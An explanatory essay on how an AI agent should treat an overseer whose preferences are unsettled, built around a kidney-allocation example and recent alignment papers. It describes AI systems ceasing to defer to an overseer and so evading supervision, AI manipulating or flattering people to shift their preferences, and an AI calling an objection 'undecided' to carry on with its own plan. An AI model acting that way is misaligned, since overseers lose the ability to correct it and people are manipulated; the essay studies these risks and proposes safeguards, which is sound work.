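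An agent that assumes every change of answer is a mistake will underestimate the reliability of an overseer who is undecided on some questions. On a retest, an overseer who has firm views on 60% of questions and tosses a coin on the rest changes answers about as often as one who has a view on every question but answers wrongly 11% of the time. If the agent mistakes the first overseer for the second, it will set the error rate e to 0.11 for every question.

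With a plan that it is 90% sure of, the agent would then value acting at 0.8 and waiting at 0.79, so it would act without asking. This is a bad decision on a question that the overseer has settled, because the overseer would have caught every bad plan, making waiting worth 0.9. The agent undervalues waiting here because it counts the overseer's coin tosses on unsettled questions as errors. Calling them errors is misleading, since the overseer has no settled view on those questions that an answer could get wrong.

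In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that this can happen even to a completely rational person. The person they describe judges options by two standards and can't rank two options when each is better by one standard. When forced to choose, the person combines the standards, but the weight on each varies a little from one occasion to the next.

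For example, suppose patient A is one point ahead of patient B on waiting time and one point behind on years gained. If waiting time has weight w and years gained has weight 1 − w, A's overall lead is w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, so the overseer picks A whenever w is above 0.5. If w is normally distributed with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the overseer picks A about 84% of the time. The overseer would always pick a patient who was ahead on both standards.

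The result is still 84% if both leads are ten points instead of one. Each patient then has a large advantage that the overseer struggles to compare with the other's. But an agent that relied on the off-switch game's model of error, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, would conclude from the 84% that the patients are close in value.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a robot with no uncertainty about this person's preferences would never defer to the person, which they interpret as evading supervision. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that learned a single best estimate from 30 noisy choices never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty often did. The conclusion doesn't apply to every robot that learns from forced choices, because an uncertain one still has to weigh the benefit of waiting against the loss from the apparent mistakes, as in the sum above.

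Their solution lets people say that two options are incomparable and has the robot learn a separate score for each standard. Deferring to a rational person is then never "dominated", meaning that neither acting nor doing nothing is better than deferring by both standards. This result is weaker than the original, because deferring may not be better than acting either. The model also assumes that the person sticks with the status quo unless the robot's plan is clearly better. That works for a proposed change to an existing arrangement, but there may be no status quo in a choice between two patients who are both waiting for a kidney.

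*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, examines a person who can't tell two options apart because their values are too close. If the robot already knows the values, deferring is always worse than acting on them, partly because the model includes a small penalty for an imprecise answer. Little is lost if the robot decides alone, since the options are nearly equal. But incomparable options can differ greatly by either standard, so an agent that treats both situations as the same kind of human limitation can stop deferring when much more is at stake.

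Benavoli and colleagues also suggest protecting the off switch more directly, by giving shutdown instructions strict priority over all the person's other preferences. The agent's estimate of how reliably the overseer chooses between patients would then not affect whether it obeys an instruction to stop.

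## Why the two cases call for different responses

Suppose an AI finds that its overseer's choice between the two kidney patients changes with the day and the wording of the question. By definition the overseer has no settled view, but the kidney still has to go to one of the patients. Whether the AI should keep asking depends partly on whether the question has a hidden answer. The overseer might have a preference that their answers express badly, or they might be bound to reach one with enough thought. There may also be no answer until they decide.

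### Three views of the hidden answer

On what could be called the noise view, a stable preference lies behind the changing answers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the formula that AI researchers most often use for this, known as Boltzmann rationality. For two patients it is the Bradley-Terry formula from the kidney studies, with

d = β(U(A) − U(B))

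U is how much the overseer values giving the kidney to each patient, and β is how reliably they choose the patient they value more. An overseer with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β always picks the patient they prefer.

There is a good case for this view. People misread tables and get tired, and an AI shouldn't copy the mistakes a doctor makes when exhausted. If errors of this kind cause the variation, an AI can combine many unreliable answers into a good estimate. The kidney participants behaved roughly as the formula predicts, changing their answers mostly on pairs that were close in their own scoring.

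Choices reveal only the product β(U(A) − U(B)). If the overseer picks A half the time, they might value the two patients equally, or they might strongly prefer one while β is 0 on this question. Anyone who lets β fall as low as necessary on any single question can always claim that the overseer has a preference, whatever the overseer answers. Holding β fixed across questions prevents this, but it also implies that an overseer who is reliable on other questions and torn on this one values the patients equally, which may be quite wrong.

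Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a refinement called resource rationality, which attributes many mistakes to people's limited time and attention. It gives more weight to choices made after longer thought, so choosing B slowly would count for more than choosing A in a hurry. It doesn't help much when the overseer thought just as carefully before each choice.

On the reflection view, the hidden answer is what the overseer would conclude if they knew more and thought longer. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity as a whole would want under such conditions. It starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. Many undecided overseers may similarly have overlooked something, such as what happens to patient A's elderly dependent, and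 would choose steadily if they considered it.

Reflection can also lead someone to an option they weren't considering. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person can't decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

Yudkowsky allowed that reflection might not produce an answer, though. He used "spread" for cases where what a person would want is unpredictable, random or too hard to compute, such as a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. He used "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it and would complain if they didn't. An overseer who would regret choosing either patient is muddled in this sense. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, likewise limits the AI to what most people would predictably want after such reflection.

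Reflection also may not lead to a single answer. Suppose the overseer first reads accounts of life on dialysis, then studies the survival statistics, and settles on A, who has waited longer. If they had studied the statistics first, they might have settled on B. Both versions of the overseer are fully informed, and nothing in the files shows which one the AI should follow. The AI could ask how the overseer would like to reflect, but they may be undecided about that too. It could instead ask what a wiser version of them would say about how to reflect, but it would first need to know what makes a version wiser.

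More information may not help. If the overseer already understands how long patient A has waited for a kidney and how many years of life patient B would gain from it, another fact about either patient won't show how much a year of waiting is worth. Reflection can still rule out some choices, because versions of the overseer that disagree about A and B might all refuse to give the kidney to a patient who would gain a single day.

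On the construction view, the overseer creates the preference by answering, so there is no hidden answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which people evaluate the options by several standards, try to weigh the results against each other, and then decide. The weighing can fail to produce a ranking. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

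This view explains how a careful, sincere person can answer A one day and B the next without making a mistake. The overseer may have stable concerns for both waiting time and years of life but no fixed rate for trading one against the other. When they decide, they are making a commitment, as people sometimes do when they choose a career. The view has more difficulty explaining regret. If answering creates the preference, it's hard to see how an answer could be wrong, yet an overseer who had misread the sheet would surely say that theirs was. A defender could reply that a choice can go against the values behind it even when those values don't single out one option.

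The three views differ on what an AI would still be unsure of if it knew everything about the world and about the overseer's brain. On the noise view, it would know which patient the overseer prefers. On the reflection view, it would know this only if every reasonable way of reflecting led to the same patient. On the construction view, it could, like the perfect simulator, predict the overseer's answer under each wording and in each mood, but none of those answers would be the real one. The overseer's preferences would still be fuzzy in a way that is distinct from ignorance and answer variability, and no further observation would remove that fuzziness.

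Different views can fit different questions. The noise view fits an overseer who clicked on the wrong column, and the reflection view fits one who is struggling with an unfamiliar medical file. The construction view seems most plausible when the overseer understands the case well but still can't weigh one large advantage against another.

### What an AI can do besides asking

When the AI is merely ignorant, it can ask the overseer or watch them decide similar cases, and all three views support this. An unsettled question calls for other responses:

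| Response | In the kidney case | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Return to the question when the overseer has had time to think | A donated kidney doesn't keep for long |
| Take a step that can be reversed | Prepare both patients for surgery | Nobody can reverse the transplant itself |
| Give a neutral account of both sides | Show the facts in several orders, as gains and as losses | Somebody has to choose which facts to include |
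| Follow an agreed default | Use the hospital's normal rule | The rule favours one of the patients |
| Hold a lottery | Toss a coin, if the overseer has approved this for such cases | The approval may itself depend on the wording |
| Drop options that are worse on every admissible ranking | Rule out a patient who is behind on every feature | Several patients may remain |

The overseer has approved the lottery, whereas the imitator copies an undecided overseer's coin tosses without asking anyone whether a coin toss is acceptable.

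A ranking of the patients is admissible if it is compatible with what the overseer cares about. Suppose patient A scores 7 for waiting time and 3 for years gained, B scores 3 and 7, and C scores 2 on both. The overseer's answers suggest that waiting time should get a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest going to years gained.

| Patient | Total if waiting time has a weight of 0.3 | Total if it has a weight of 0.7 |
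|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| B | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

C is worse than A and B on every admissible ranking, so the AI can rule out C without deciding which ranking is right. It can't choose between A and B this way. If it averaged the two columns, A and B would both score 5 and look tied, and an extra month of life for A would then seem to make A the better option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention using ranges as scores as one way to show such gaps in the ranking.

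Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, propose a stricter rule for people whose preferences can change. The AI may follow a plan only if the plan is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every set of preferences the person could come to have:

value of the plan under θ ≥ value of doing nothing under θ, for every θ

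Here θ stands for the person's state of mind, including their preferences. The AI picks a passing plan that no other passing plan can improve on for some θ without being worse for another.

If the AI does nothing, the hospital's normal rule applies. If that rule would give the kidney to B, the AI may not switch to A, because A scores lower than B when waiting time has a weight of 0.3. If the rule would give it to C, or if the kidney would go to waste, both A and B pass the strict rule. The strict rule is therefore most useful when the default is bad. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be too restrictive, because sometimes only doing nothing passes. They compared eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when preferences change, and found that all eight either risked unwelcome influence or were too cautious.

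The three views lead to different advice about an unsettled question:

| View | What the AI should do | What the overseer's next answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Collect more answers, preferably careful ones, and act on the best estimate | Another imperfect reading of the same preference |
| Reflection | Provide facts and time, and act where reflection would predictably lead to one answer | An early guess at the conclusion |
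| Construction | Let the overseer decide under fair conditions, and keep the options open until then | A decision that creates the preference |

The three views agree on more than the table suggests. On all of them, the AI can drop C, take small, reversible steps, and present the facts fairly. None gives it a reason to fill the gap with its own preference. They disagree mainly about waiting, which has little point on the noise view when the best estimate is good enough, but which may give the overseer time they need to make up their mind on the construction view.

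Yudkowsky advises that when spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, it should leave options open and wait for people to decide. He also wants the AI to require much stronger evidence that people would approve of a plan than that they would regret it. A kidney agent that followed this advice would drop a plan that the overseer seemed likely to regret, but wouldn't start one just because the overseer seemed likely to approve.

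An AI that waited indefinitely, hedging between A and B in case the overseer's preferences stayed unsettled, would waste the kidney. A deadline solves part of the problem if everyone knows in advance which default applies when it passes.

### The cost of confusing the two

An AI can err by pressing an undecided overseer for an answer, or by leaving a question open when the overseer has a view and would gladly state it.

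| | The overseer has a settled view | The question is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The AI asks directly and acts on the answer | It learns the view at little cost | It may create a view and record it as one the overseer already had |
| The AI holds the matter open | It delays, and a default may override the overseer's view | The overseer keeps the chance to decide, at the cost of a delay |

Pressing an undecided overseer for an answer can have lasting effects. Carroll and colleagues describe "reward lock-in", in which an AI learns a person's preferences once and then keeps steering the person back to them. If the overseer happened to say A when asked, the AI would treat later doubts as a departure from their real preference. Relearning the preferences periodically might not fix this, because a person the AI has been steering back to A may repeat A.

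Some invented numbers show how the two mistakes trade off. A direct question costs 1, for the overseer's time, plus 10 if it pushes an undecided overseer into a view. Holding the matter open costs 4, whether or not the overseer has a view. Let q be the chance that the question is unsettled, and suppose that a direct question always pushes an undecided overseer. Asking is then cheaper when

1 + 10q < 4

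This holds only if q is below 0.3, so the AI should leave the question open even when it thinks the overseer is somewhat more likely than not to have a view.

The threshold depends heavily on how often a question pushes an undecided overseer into a view. If it does so half the time, asking is better than holding the matter open when q is below 60%. If it does so less than 30% of the time, asking is always better. A more careful question could also change the result. Suppose the AI presents both sides fairly, which raises the base loss to 2 but pushes only one undecided overseer in five into a view. The expected loss is then 2 + 2q. This is lower than the direct question's when q is above 12.5%, and lower than that of holding the matter open unless q is 100%.

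The penalty of 10 would also differ across the three views. On the noise view, a pushy question can distort an answer but can't create the underlying preference, so the penalty is small and the AI should nearly always ask. On the reflection view, the harm depends on whether the question led the overseer away from the conclusion they would otherwise have reached. On the construction view, every answer creates a preference, and the harm comes from letting the AI's wording determine how the overseer weighs the considerations, so an overseer who makes up their mind after a fair question may not be harmed.

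### How AI wording moves opinions

An AI that is rewarded whenever people are satisfied may benefit from changing what satisfies them. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. The system loses 100 points for the first one, because Bob doesn't want to see it, but seeing it makes him a believer, so each later one earns 100 points. The running total is −100 after the first, 0 after the second and +100 after the third, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. An overseer with no view may have no initial objection. If the first attempt at influence lost no points, the system would be ahead after the second step.

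Carroll and colleagues see a similar danger in RLHF, because people judge a chatbot's reply after reading it. Training can therefore reward replies that win people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out information. Having the AI plan fewer steps ahead removes some of these incentives but not all, since clickbait works immediately.

Later approval doesn't prove that the influence was harmless either. In another of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health instead, because this satisfies her more. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

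Recent experiments show that AI wording moves people's opinions. In the two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a total of 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI assistant that suggested text favouring one side. A survey afterwards found that participants' attitudes had moved towards that side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons among the topics. According to Scientific American, participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their thinking, and warnings before or after the task didn't reduce the effect.

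A conversation can have a similar effect. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 83 people discussed a topic with one of three chatbots. Of the people whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 33% for the chatbot that agreed and 31% for the balanced one. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. People may therefore change their answers even after a balanced account, although some of the 31% might have done so without any chatbot, as people do in retests.

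These results don't show that weak opinions shift more than strong ones. Only four of the 83 people started out neutral, and an average shift in attitudes could come from undecided people, people with firm views or both. Undecided people are plausibly easier to sway, and Enke and Graeber's finding that people who were nervous about mistakes were more likely to follow expert advice suggests the same. But an AI couldn't use any of these figures to estimate how often its questions sway an undecided overseer.

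People may also adopt an AI's words as their own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers wrote a paragraph stating their opinion, then edited an AI-written version. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph had. The AI may have found better words for a view they already held. But if an overseer has no view, their agreement with the AI's summary of what they think is poor evidence that the summary is right.

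Feeling in control offers little protection against an AI's influence. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) felt in charge while writing with an opinionated AI, and the study suggests that this feeling may have hidden the AI's real influence, which was on the selection of ideas. One participant who disagreed with the AI still accepted a few of its suggestions, partly to see how they worked. Similarly, an overseer reviewing an AI's list of considerations about two patients could reject its recommendation and still weigh only the considerations it listed.

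These experiments dealt with public issues, and most of the AIs were built to take sides. A short factual question about two patients should have less influence. But by Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system influences someone whenever their preferences develop differently than they would have without it, and even a neutral summary can do that. Carroll and colleagues don't want to ban all such influence, because people use a tutor or a therapy chatbot in order to change.

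### Calling the overseer undecided for convenience

The main objection to treating unsettled questions differently is that it gives the AI an excuse to follow its own plan. The AI could claim that the overseer has no real view to defer to. It could do this without meaning to deceive, because if training rewards finished tasks, it may learn to interpret hesitation as indecision so that it can finish more of them.

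Yudkowsky warns of a similar hazard among people, who he thinks are too inclined to interfere in others' lives "for their own good" and too bad at predicting what others would want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks other people should accept Fred's answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes over his protests. Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to every AI, and argues that giving Fred a genie that warned him about a dangerous wish and then granted it anyway would not help him. But the ordinary human rule seems appropriate for a choice between two eligible patients, because that choice is not a catastrophe the overseer needs protection from.

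One safeguard is to bar the AI from choosing for itself when it finds a question unsettled. It may wait, follow the default, hold an approved lottery or ask more carefully. Someone else has to set the default, and the AI has to stop its own plan while the question is open. Otherwise, an AI already carrying out its plan could gain time by calling the overseer's objection undecided. Giving shutdown instructions strict priority, as Benavoli and colleagues suggest, would also help.

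The AI should also bear the burden of proving that a question is unsettled, because its diagnoses can often be wrong even when its tests are good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are unsettled, and the tests correctly flag 90% of those but wrongly flag 10% of the rest. They will flag 90 unsettled questions and 90 settled ones, so half of the diagnoses will be wrong. In the earlier example, a 50% chance that a question is unsettled is enough to justify holding it open instead of asking directly. It would not justify overriding an answer the overseer has already given, since half of those answers would express a real view. The amount of proof required should therefore depend on what the AI plans to do with the diagnosis.

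An AI that chooses its own tests can conclude that almost any overseer is undecided, since even one with a firm view will give inconsistent answers if asked often enough. The builders should fix the number of questions, their wording and the pass mark in advance, and somebody other than the AI should check the results.

It is harder to decide whether to tell the overseer about the diagnosis. An overseer who knows about it can correct a slip, explain a change of mind, or challenge an AI that is wrongly ignoring their answers. But being told might also lead them to pick a patient just to avoid looking indecisive, or to believe the AI when it wrongly says they are undecided. Their reply isn't a reliable test of the diagnosis, since the philosophers who claimed stable opinions in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study were no less affected by wording than the others.

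The case for telling the overseer seems stronger, because the decision is theirs even if their account of their own mind is unreliable. The AI can reduce the risk of swaying them by showing them the conflicting answers with the wordings that produced them, and by asking them to write down their reasons before it offers any explanation of its own. It should tell them before it acts on the diagnosis, or as soon as possible if the kidney must be allocated immediately.

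If the overseer then says they have decided on A, the AI should follow that choice, even if its tests were right and the overseer had no view an hour earlier. But it should record the choice as a new decision, which the overseer can reopen, and not as proof that they had favoured A all along. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two or neither. When an overseer has just settled the question, the AI should follow the later one. If the overseer still gives A and B on different days, averaging the answers would amount to choosing between them at random, which nobody has approved.
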